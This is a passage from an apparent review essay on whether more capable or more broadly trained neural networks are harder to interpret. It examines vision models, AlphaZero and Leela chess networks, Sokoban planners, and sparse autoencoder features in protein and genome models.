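Older work suggests that this difference matters. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared units with a list of 1,197 labelled concepts. It took the image regions that produced the top 0.5% of a unit's activations and divided their overlap with a concept by the total area covered by either. If the unit's regions cover 100 pixels, dogs cover 300 and they share 40, the score is 40/360, or 0.11. The paper treated any score above 0.04 as a match, then counted how many different concepts a network's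 units matched.

An earlier version of this work, *Network Dissection* (2017), found that networks trained without human labels had many units for textures but relatively few for objects. These networks all had the AlexNet design and learned from tasks such as colouring grey pictures. The project page reports that none was nearly as readable as networks trained with labels. Some of the tasks used video or sound, so the data were not always the same, but the finding makes the type of training a serious alternative to breadth as an explanation for foundation models' low scores.

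The same work also compared networks that had the same design and were all trained with labels, but on different data. Networks trained to name 365 kinds of scene matched more concepts than those trained on 205 kinds, despite seeing fewer pictures (1.6 million compared with 2.4 million). That fits the diversity hypothesis. But networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of object, matched fewer concepts than either. Photographs of scenes usually contain many objects, so they may be more varied in the way that matters. Or the test may have favoured scene networks, since 468 of its concepts were kinds of scene. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit for a concept missing from the list gets a low score, however clear the unit is.

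Colin and colleagues' choice of pictures could also have favoured the supervised networks. They trained every autoencoder on ImageNet, took the test photographs from it and selected features that mattered for naming its categories. A foundation model may also have clear features for diagrams, written words or medical scans, but the test was unlikely to include these. The study therefore shows that foundation models' features for everyday photographs are harder to read, but this may not be true of their other features.

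The study also cannot rule out a link between capability and readability. Colin and colleagues call the two "largely orthogonal", meaning mostly unrelated, because none of the correlations with performance was statistically significant. With only six networks, however, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant. The correlation between accuracy at marking out regions of a picture and description match was −0.77 ($p$ = 0.072), just short of that threshold. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and pointing was −0.48, and the data are compatible with anything from about −0.93 to 0.54. That correlation is about −0.7 when calculated from the networks' ranks instead of their scores.

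The two supervised networks, ViT-S and ViT-B, allow a rough comparison by size. ViT-B is twice as wide and almost equally accurate. It scored six points higher on pointing but no higher on description match. The pointing result fits the idea that features are less crowded in a wider network, but this is only one pair, and ViT-B's dictionary also had twice as many features.

### Can both results be right?

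These results could be reconciled if variety within a task makes a network easier to read and variety across tasks makes it harder. Training on more levels of CoinRun encourages a network to learn what buzzsaws look like in general, without adding many new things to recognise. A foundation model has to handle street signs, X-rays and paintings, so it may need to pack many more features into the same space. In the toy models, variety within a task corresponds to adding training examples while keeping the set of features fixed, which replaces memorised cases with general features. Variety across tasks corresponds to adding features while keeping the width fixed, which crowds them together.

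This is a conjecture, and the evidence for its second half is weak. In Li and Webb's experiments, training on ten rules instead of two made the abstract explanation more accurate. Adding logic gates to Méloux and colleagues' networks reduced the number of competing explanations. Both changes are more like adding tasks than adding examples of one task, but the tasks were tiny and closely related.

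A simpler possibility is that broader training makes a network easier to read until it stops memorising, and then makes little difference. In CoinRun, the readable share plateaued at about 30,000 training levels, when the networks could already complete 99% of new ones. All six vision transformers generalise well, so broader training might not make them any easier to read, and the differences between them would come mainly from their training methods. Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from larger datasets, which is compatible with this, though their forced-choice test was too crude to settle the question.

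Researchers could test these ideas by training copies of one transformer to classify pictures, each on the same number of labelled examples. Some copies would be trained only on animals, with few or many breeds and backgrounds, and others also on vehicles, buildings and medical scans. Participants would then try to interpret only the animal features in each copy. If variety across tasks makes features harder to read, the animal features should become less readable as unrelated subjects are added. If breadth matters only while a network is memorising, their readability should stay about the same, provided every copy is still trained on enough animal pictures to recognise new ones.

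## Do superhuman chess and puzzle networks hold ideas that people cannot grasp?

Chess networks are useful for studying capability because they play extremely well without being broad or especially large. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and it became better than the best people and the best earlier chess programs. The main body of its network has a little over 20 million weights, about as many as a mid-sized image classifier. If skill beyond human level makes a network's concepts alien, as Olah expected, AlphaZero should have alien concepts.

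Researchers can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved as its play improves from random to world-class. As in the ResNet-50 training run, the task and the network's size stay fixed. The comparison doesn't completely isolate capability, because the network learns from its own games, which change as it improves. For example, it starts by giving all 20 possible first moves equal probability, but by the end the spread is equivalent to about seven equally likely moves.

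AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search program that uses these suggestions to try out possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues note in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) that AlphaZero's play is superhuman when the two work together. A similar network playing without search has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is very strong but not far beyond the best people. Studies of the network alone therefore examine something more like an expert's intuition than the full superhuman system.

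### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In the published version of that paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's network represents concepts that human players use. They wrote each concept as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. "Bishop pair", for example, returns 1 if the player to move has bishops on both colours of square, and 0 otherwise. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with handwritten formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 of their own.

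They trained a separate linear probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint. Let $z_n$ be the 16,384 numbers that make up a layer's activity in position $n$, and $c_n$ the concept's value there. For concepts with a numerical score, the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The last term penalizes large weights, which pushes the probe to use only a few of the 16,384 numbers. The probes learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games, and the researchers tested them on 30,000 others. They scored each probe by

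$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_n (c_n-\hat c_n)^2}{\sum_n (c_n-\bar c)^2},$$

where $\hat c_n$ is the prediction and $\bar c$ the concept's average. If three positions have mobility scores of 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, then $r^2$ is 0.75. Always predicting the average would give 0. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, since anything readable there doesn't come from training.

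For many concepts, the probes did poorly for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then improved quickly. By 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an $r^2$ above 0.75. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, which depends on the opponent's possible replies.

McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict the network's estimate of who was winning. Early in training, material (the value of each side's pieces) contributed most to the prediction. King safety and mobility became important later. The relative values of the pieces settled close to the ones that beginners learn.

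Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a coauthor of the paper, then studied games between checkpoints and explained the improvement in ordinary chess terms. The network from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. By 64,000 steps, the main gain was in judging king safety. Over this period, the network became stronger and its concepts became easier to find. Kramnik's comparisons stop at 128,000 steps, so they do not cover the last seven-eighths of training.

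When the researchers retrained the network from a different random start, the concepts developed in much the same way, but its choice of moves was less consistent. In one well-known opening position, the networks from two of four training runs assigned about 90% probability to one reply, while the other two assigned more than 85% to a different reply. Human experts consider the replies about equally good. An explanation of the concepts could therefore carry over from one run to another even if a prediction of the next move would not.

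### Why some concepts became harder to decode

As the network got stronger, some probes for Stockfish's human formulas became less accurate. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict from the network during training, then harder. After about 100,000 steps, one of its scores for material also became less predictable from the network's later layers. This decline looks like the start of Olah's alien stage.

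But the formulas come from Stockfish, a weaker player. Its threat score combines the threats on the board with a judgement of how much each one matters. A network could represent every threat and still weight them differently than Stockfish does. Consistent with this, probes for specific threats, such as a possible capture of the queen, were much more accurate than the probe for the combined score. A simple difference in piece counts also became easier to read in deeper layers, unlike Stockfish's more complicated score.

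McGrath and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the decline in later layers. The network may use the information in earlier layers and then discard it, or it may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Neither would mean that the network had replaced a human concept with a non-human one.

The researchers also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to predict the result. Any chess player could follow this explanation of the mismatch between the network and the human-designed formula.

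But the probes leave much of the network unexplained. Their accuracy usually stopped rising by about the tenth of the 20 layers, so the later layers may mostly choose moves or compute things the researchers didn't probe for. McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's activity down into recurring patterns without choosing concepts in advance, and most of those in later layers remain unexplained.

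### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people don't already have. They compared two versions of AlphaZero whose ratings differed by 75 points, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the other. They kept only positions where the two disagreed about the best move, because the difference was likely to involve something learned late in training.

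For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activity that separated them:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z^{+}_{t} \ \ge\ v\cdot z^{-}_{t,j}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le \tilde T .$$

Here $z^{+}_{t}$ is the activity $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z^{-}_{t,j}$ is the activity at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at move $j$. The limits $T$ and $\tilde T$ set how far the lines run and how late they can branch. The idea is that a plan increases something, such as the activity of the player's pieces, all the way along the chosen line. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Minimizing the sum of the sizes of $v$'s entries favours a direction that uses few units. (The calculation also has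 to exclude the trivial solution $v=0$.)

This produced many candidates, including familiar concepts and ones that fitted only a single position. The researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** For each candidate, they collected other positions in which the same direction separated good lines from worse ones. They took an earlier checkpoint that chose AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Checkpoints that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games instead improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
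- **Novelty.** They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, then extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's set always reconstructed it more accurately than the human set, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter is based on a more general difference between AlphaZero's games and human games. In one late layer, activity from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for human games, although the positions were no more varied by the same measure. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something missing from human ones, but people may still be able to understand a concept that is missing from the games they have played.

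To test whether people could learn the concepts, the researchers recruited four of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

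| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a black pawn can immediately attack it, then retreats it to a second square. The detour lures the pawn forward and weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the second square, which is the natural move and seems to save time. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards.

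Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces above winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. The researchers concluded that this player probably hadn't learned the concept, and suggested that it might be inherently difficult or take more examples to learn.

### How much can four grandmasters show?

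The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. Across 13 concepts, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error is hard to reconcile with their own counts, which imply at least 0.3. If studying the solutions made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight against two would occur about 11% of the time.

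The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers used this control for the student networks. The players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players already search for unusual ideas, so a reminder to do so should affect them less. But the scores could also understate what the players learned, because some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

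The teachability filter makes it impossible to say how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. It would probably have removed any concepts that are too hard to teach before a grandmaster saw them. But the rejected 97.6% aren't necessarily beyond people, since some may already have been present in the earlier checkpoints and others may not have been real concepts at all. The filter also tested whether one version of AlphaZero could learn from another, which may be quite different from teaching a person.

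So the study gives some evidence that people can learn ideas absent from human play. It can't show that they could learn all such ideas, and its method was poorly suited to finding ones they couldn't learn.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

A network might use familiar concepts but combine them in a way that nobody can follow. The main test case for this has been Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether one of its networks, run without the search program, looks ahead to future moves or only recognises promising patterns on the current board. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

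The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve but a smaller version could not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. The researchers looked for signs of the third move in the network while it was choosing the first.

One test was activation patching, which replaces part of the network's activity on one chess position with its activity on a slightly different position. Replacing the activity on the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's destination and the square that differed between the two positions, even the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

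They also found an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, that often connected the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or lower. A simple probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised network.

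These tests are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult tactical positions, but they don't show what algorithm it uses. Jenner and colleagues did not know why the opponent's reply seemed to matter so little, or how look-ahead combines with simpler rules of thumb. They also didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

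Even a correct account of look-ahead may not explain the move the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the network's top move after each layer by switching off the contributions of later layers. In thousands of puzzles, the top move was correct at a middle layer but wrong at the final output. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, look-ahead was working normally.

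The network seemed to fail because its later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to counter this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. A chess player can easily understand a bias towards safety, but someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move.

### Can people read a whole chess network?

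Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to cover more of the computation. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network, and trained sparse replacements for both its attention layers and the layers between them. The replacements work much like sparse autoencoders, but imitate what a layer does instead of reconstructing its activity. Three chess players then rated how consistently each feature responded to one thing, on a scale from 1 to 5:

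| What the players rated | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Features that replace the layers between attention layers | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Features that replace attention | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players had ratings of about 1,000, 2,000 and 2,100, so all were far weaker than the network. They could still recognise patterns in its features, which is evidence against the idea that only an equally strong player could understand the network. Single neurons scored low even though the network was trained only on chess, so narrow training evidently doesn't guarantee readable neurons. However, the study didn't compare the network with a more broadly trained one on the same scale.

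In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to a feature that detects the player's own pawns, which was active on a pawn near White's king. When they switched the feature off there, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. Their analysis suggests that the network was giving too much weight to defence, much as in the forgotten puzzles.

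A few detailed cases don't explain the whole network. The researchers checked selected features against handwritten rules, and some rules matched a feature's activity only partly. For example, a rule for one kind of forced loss of a rook or queen held in 71.5% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 11.6% of the cases that fitted the rule. The researchers could not interpret some other features.

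*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) suggests looking for the effects of skill in the network's deeper attention layers, which it uses more at higher skill levels. The comparison is unusually clean because the network's weights stay fixed as its skill level rises. However, computation in deeper layers isn't necessarily harder to understand.

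### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network trained on the game represents a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance, and that this plan affects what the network does.

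The network's plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. At the start, the network often moves in circles, which gives it extra time to compute before it commits to a push. Training rewards this habit. Someone watching only the moves could easily mistake it for a flaw, but it makes sense once the internal plan is visible. The researchers also used what they learned to make the network work on much larger puzzles than it was trained on.

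*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further and describes a planning mechanism in which particular channels hold paths and small grids of weights extend them. This mechanism is closer to an algorithm than anything researchers have found in Leela. But Sandmann and colleagues point out that work on learned algorithms, including planning in Sokoban, has concentrated on how they succeed. Leela's forgotten puzzles show why it is also important to study how they fail.

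### Unreadable, or only unnamed?

*Chessformer* (2026) describes the behaviour of the best chess engines as "opaque even to experts". This description fits many individual moves, but people can understand some of the ideas behind them after studying enough examples. Chess masters who went through AlphaZero's games noticed one idea that was new enough to attract attention but can be explained in a sentence: AlphaZero often advances the pawn at the edge of the board towards the opponent's castled king, where the pawn restricts the king's movement.

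*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tries to produce such explanations automatically. It explains an engine's preference for one move over another in terms of motifs, such as restricted pieces or passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), and tests whether the explanation holds in unseen continuations. The method also works for Go, draughts and shogi without further tuning. Eight large language models given the same task often offered superficial observations. Even a good explanation of this kind describes why a move is strong, which may differ from how the network found it.

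The concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted are harder to put into words. They admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common, even though a grandmaster got better at solving them. They also point out that any description in existing words will make a new concept sound like an old one. Chess players may need new terms for some of these ideas, as they once did for the fork and the pin.

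In chess, the evidence favours the view that superhuman networks hold concepts people haven't named, rather than concepts people can't grasp. Researchers have found familiar concepts in AlphaZero and readable features in Leela, and grandmasters seem to have learned at least some of the new concepts. The parts that remain unexplained may have nothing to do with superhuman skill. Lin and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why they couldn't interpret some features: the sparse replacements make errors, some features need several dimensions, or people have a limited ability to recognise patterns on the board. Only the third would support Olah's prediction.

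A more direct test would extract features from several checkpoints of the same network and have the same players rate them all. If superhuman skill makes features harder to read, those from later checkpoints should get lower ratings. Grandmasters could also study some of the candidates that failed the teachability filter, while a control group studies ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. This could reveal concepts that people can't learn.

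## What do protein and genome models show where human knowledge is incomplete?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Even an expert can rarely tell from the letters what a stretch of the protein does, whereas the chess players who studied AlphaZero's features could at least read the board. Researchers therefore depend on databases to name the features in a protein network, and those databases are incomplete. This makes proteins a good test of whether a network becomes hard to understand when it learns things that people haven't recorded.

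A protein language model learns by filling in blanks. During training, a program hides about 15% of the amino acids in a natural protein (each position in the chain is called a residue). The model then gives every possible amino acid a probability at each hidden position. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_i$ the true amino acid at position $i$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i \mid \text{visible residues}).$$

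Guessing evenly among the 20 common amino acids gives a loss of about 3.0 per blank. Giving the correct amino acid a probability of 25% lowers the loss to about 1.4.

The training data don't include what a protein does or how it folds, but patterns that reflect both help the model predict missing residues. Suppose a positively charged residue and a negatively charged one are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. If one charge reverses during evolution, the other often does too, so each residue helps to predict the other. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) concluded that ESM-2, a widely studied family of these models, predicts structure mostly from stored statistics of this kind and not from physics.

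The models learn from millions of sequences, but biologists need slow experiments to work out what each stretch of protein does. One standard database of short functional patterns listed only about 350 as of 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. A model could easily have learned patterns that biologists haven't named.

### Matching features to a database

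In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters. Each layer represents a residue with 320 numbers, and each autoencoder had a dictionary of 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that experts curate by hand. Many of the concepts are domains, which are self-contained parts of a protein that can be hundreds of residues long.

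They scored each pair of a feature and a concept by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the feature's active residues that carry the label, and $R$ is the share of labelled domains in which the feature is active at least once. Counting whole domains makes a big difference. One feature was active on just two positions in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinase domains in the test set. Counted by residue, its $R$ would be 0.011 and its $F_1$ about 0.02. Counted by domain, both are 1.

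Simon and Zou counted a match with a concept only if the $F_1$ was above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on a second set. They found up to 2,548 matches per layer for the autoencoder's features and at most 46 for single neurons. The features covered 143 concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and repeated the whole procedure, hundreds of features still matched individual amino acids, but none matched a biological concept.

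The dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the layer has neurons, which partly explains the gap between 2,548 and 46. The 46 neurons are 14% of the layer's 320, and Simon and Zou report that fewer than 20% of features had a Swiss-Prot label. Dividing 2,548 by the 10,240 features would give 25%, but the 2,548 appears to count a feature twice if it matches two concepts. The number of different concepts is better evidence that the autoencoder helped.

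More than 80% of the features therefore matched nothing in Swiss-Prot, even though the researchers had trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one that agreed best with the database.

They also asked a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe 1,200 features from examples and then predict how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.72, and it hardly depended on whether the feature had a good Swiss-Prot match. Many unmatched features therefore seem to follow a pattern that can be put into words. But Claude was also given each protein's name and recorded function, and it predicted only the feature's peak activity in the whole protein. A description could therefore score well by naming the right protein family without explaining why the feature responds to particular residues.

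### A feature that exposed a missing entry

One of the matched features, number 939, is active on a single residue in the Nudix box, a short pattern that binds metal in a family of enzymes. Simon and Zou found that all but one of the proteins with high activity had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. In the unlabelled protein, the region around the active residue closely resembled the labelled examples, and InterPro, a separate database, listed a Nudix motif for it. The apparent false positive was therefore a label missing from Swiss-Prot.

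A single missing label in the database hardly affects a feature's score, but many could leave a good feature without a match. Suppose a feature is active on exactly one residue in each of 100 proteins, all of which contain the same motif, and the database labels the motif in only 30 of them. Then $P$ is 0.3, $R$ is 1 and $F_1$ is 0.46, so the feature counts as unmatched.

A concept can also be missing from the list altogether. Another feature responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists have named but that has no label in Swiss-Prot.

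Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, tested how far better labels could close the gap. They trained new autoencoders on the same small model and described each residue's surroundings with 44 measurements, mostly of how the protein's backbone bends, twists and packs. For each feature, they trained a program to predict from these measurements where the feature would be active. They also tried database labels, short sequence patterns and position in the chain.

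In the fourth layer, 93.5% of features had a statistically significant link to at least one of these, compared with 57% for InterPro labels attached to whole proteins. But a significant link can be very weak. The researchers scored the geometric predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.01. Among features with a significant link to geometry, only 6% scored above 0.6, and 82% scored below 0.3. So people can account for either nearly all of this small model's features or a small minority, depending on the standard. Even predicting a feature well from 44 measurements doesn't yet identify what it represents.

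Geometry also showed that many existing names are coarse. Four features that matched the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain" were active on different parts of the domain. All four count as named by the usual measure, but their shared label doesn't describe how they differ.

### What changes in a larger ESM-2 model

The ESM-2 models come in many sizes and learn from the same kind of data, so breadth of training stays fixed as size grows. Capability still rises with size, since the larger models are better at predicting which residues touch.

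Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the 8-million-parameter model with one of 3 billion parameters. They gave both dictionaries of 20,480 features, with 100 active at a time, and used a matching rule based on Simon and Zou's. These are the results for the standard type of autoencoder:

| | 8 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
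|---|---|---|
| Concepts matched, of 476 | 95 (20%) | 233 (49%) |
| Domains matched, of 256 | 72 | 195 |
| Short motifs matched, of 37 | 3 | 5 |
| Matching pairs of feature and concept | 844 | 2,461 |

The share of features that matched a known concept rose from at most 4% in the smaller model to at most 12% in the larger, more capable one. One might expect the opposite if knowledge beyond the human record made features unrecognisable. Nearly all of the newly matched concepts were domains, so the larger model's features are mainly better at separating kinds of protein that biologists had already catalogued.

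Some of the gap between 20% and 49%, however, probably comes from the autoencoders' settings. The larger model represents each residue with 2,560 numbers and the smaller one with 320, so a dictionary of 20,480 features is eight times as wide as the larger model's layer and 64 times as wide as the smaller one's. Allowing 100 active features to describe only 320 numbers also does little to make the autoencoder find a few meaningful ones. With different settings, Simon and Zou matched 143 of 433 concepts (33%) in the same small model, though their count may combine several layers.

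Parsan and colleagues note that comparing only two model sizes can't show whether the improvement levels off. Setlur and colleagues repeated their analysis on a layer of the 35-million-parameter model and got results similar to those for the 8-million-parameter model, so a fourfold increase in size made little difference by their measure. Counting known concepts can't show whether a large model has more unknown ones, and at least 88% of the larger model's features matched no known concept.

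### Inside a structure predictor and a genome model

ESMFold predicts a protein's 3D shape from the activity of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model. Parsan and colleagues replaced that activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction of a single layer and tested 17 proteins on which ESMFold normally does reasonably well. The average error was 3.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.9 when ESMFold received the real layer and 15.1 when it received nothing from ESM-2. Between 8 and 32 active autoencoder features per residue were enough for reasonable predictions. These features can therefore carry most of the information ESMFold needs, even though most features in such autoencoders have no label.

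In another experiment, researchers turned down a feature linked to water-avoiding amino acids while ESMFold predicted the shape of myoglobin. The predicted surface exposed to water grew by 31.5%. The shift persisted when ESMFold still received the correct sequence, which is good evidence that the feature affected the predicted shape directly, though this result covers only one feature in one protein.

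In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied the part of ESMFold that folds the protein. This part keeps one set of numbers for each residue and another for each pair of residues. A probe on the last layer of ESM-2 scored 0.64 at detecting which residues touch, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Adding features from the folding part raised the score to 0.95. They made almost no difference to predictions about single residues, such as whether one belongs to an enzyme's active site. The folding part therefore adds mostly geometry, which researchers can check against the predicted shape without a database of functions.

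Liu and colleagues gave a language model 8,567 active features, and it named all of them. Of the 3,502 single-residue features it classed as spatial, 1,270 had no database annotation in any of their examples, and it named them from the surrounding structure alone. This is encouraging, but naming features this way can't reveal a concept beyond current science. For single-residue features, the language model had to choose among seven familiar categories, with no "unknown" option.

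Liu and colleagues then estimated which features drive which others. Known biochemistry supported about 73% of these connections. The rejected ones include a link from features for glycine and histidine to one for pairs of bonded cysteines, although neither glycine nor histidine can form that bond. A rejected connection might reflect a mislabelled feature, a flaw in the tracing method, a shortcut in the network or unfamiliar chemistry. The 73% figure is generous, because vague connections are easy to explain plausibly. One supported link runs from leucine to residues that are close in space but far apart in the chain, on the grounds that leucine tends to be buried inside the protein and buried residues tend to be near each other.

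In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) built InterProt, a tool for viewing ESM-2's features on protein sequences and structures. They found some features that appear across many proteins and others that respond strongly only to a particular protein family. Some features helped predict a protein's properties but had no known function, and Adams and colleagues treat these as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

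Researchers found a feature in the genome model Evo 2 that seemed to detect prophages, which are virus genomes embedded in the DNA of bacteria. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, tested the feature on other genomes. In some, its activity matched the prophages cleanly, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. As a detector it scored 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activity. "Prophage" is a useful but incomplete name for this feature, and a few well-chosen examples would not have shown that it is incomplete.

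### Why a feature has no name

These studies suggest three reasons why a feature might go unnamed. The label may be missing, as it is for the hexapeptide beta helix. The method may have failed, for instance because the autoencoder produced a feature that corresponds to nothing the network uses, or because the matching rule was too strict. Or the concept may be beyond current science. Different tests can help to tell these apart:

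| Test | Label missing | Method failed | Beyond current science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another database or a structural measurement predicts where the feature is active | Yes | Rarely | No |
| The feature reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Switching it off changes the network's predictions more than switching off a comparable feature | Usually | Often not | Usually |
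| Mutations where it is active change how the protein works in the laboratory | Often | No more than elsewhere | Often |

Researchers have tried parts of this list, mostly on features that already have labels. Setlur and colleagues switched off 200 features across 947 proteins and found that many changed the model's predicted contacts in the expected way, and more than switching off comparable features did. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that proteins lost more function in laboratory experiments when a mutation silenced a labelled feature at more positions. Applying the same test to unlabelled features would show which of them are worth a biologist's attention. Retraining also matters because two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, as Parsan and colleagues acknowledge.

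A feature that passed the last three tests and failed the first would be a good candidate for new biology, but it might still be easy to understand. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features that point to residues nobody had previously linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. If experiments confirm the link, it will be a new fact, but the idea that a residue stabilises a protein is an ordinary one. The binding sites that Simon and Zou propose for some bacterial enzymes would also be new facts involving a familiar idea. To show that a concept is hard to grasp, researchers would have to give experts many examples and time to study them, as Schut and colleagues did with grandmasters, and find that the experts still couldn't predict where the feature would be active.

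### Complicated circuits for simple biology

If protein models were hard to understand mainly because some biology is unknown, the parts of a model that deal with textbook facts should be easy to explain. One such fact is that cells begin almost every protein with the amino acid methionine. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) traced how the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 model predicts a missing amino acid at the start of a protein.

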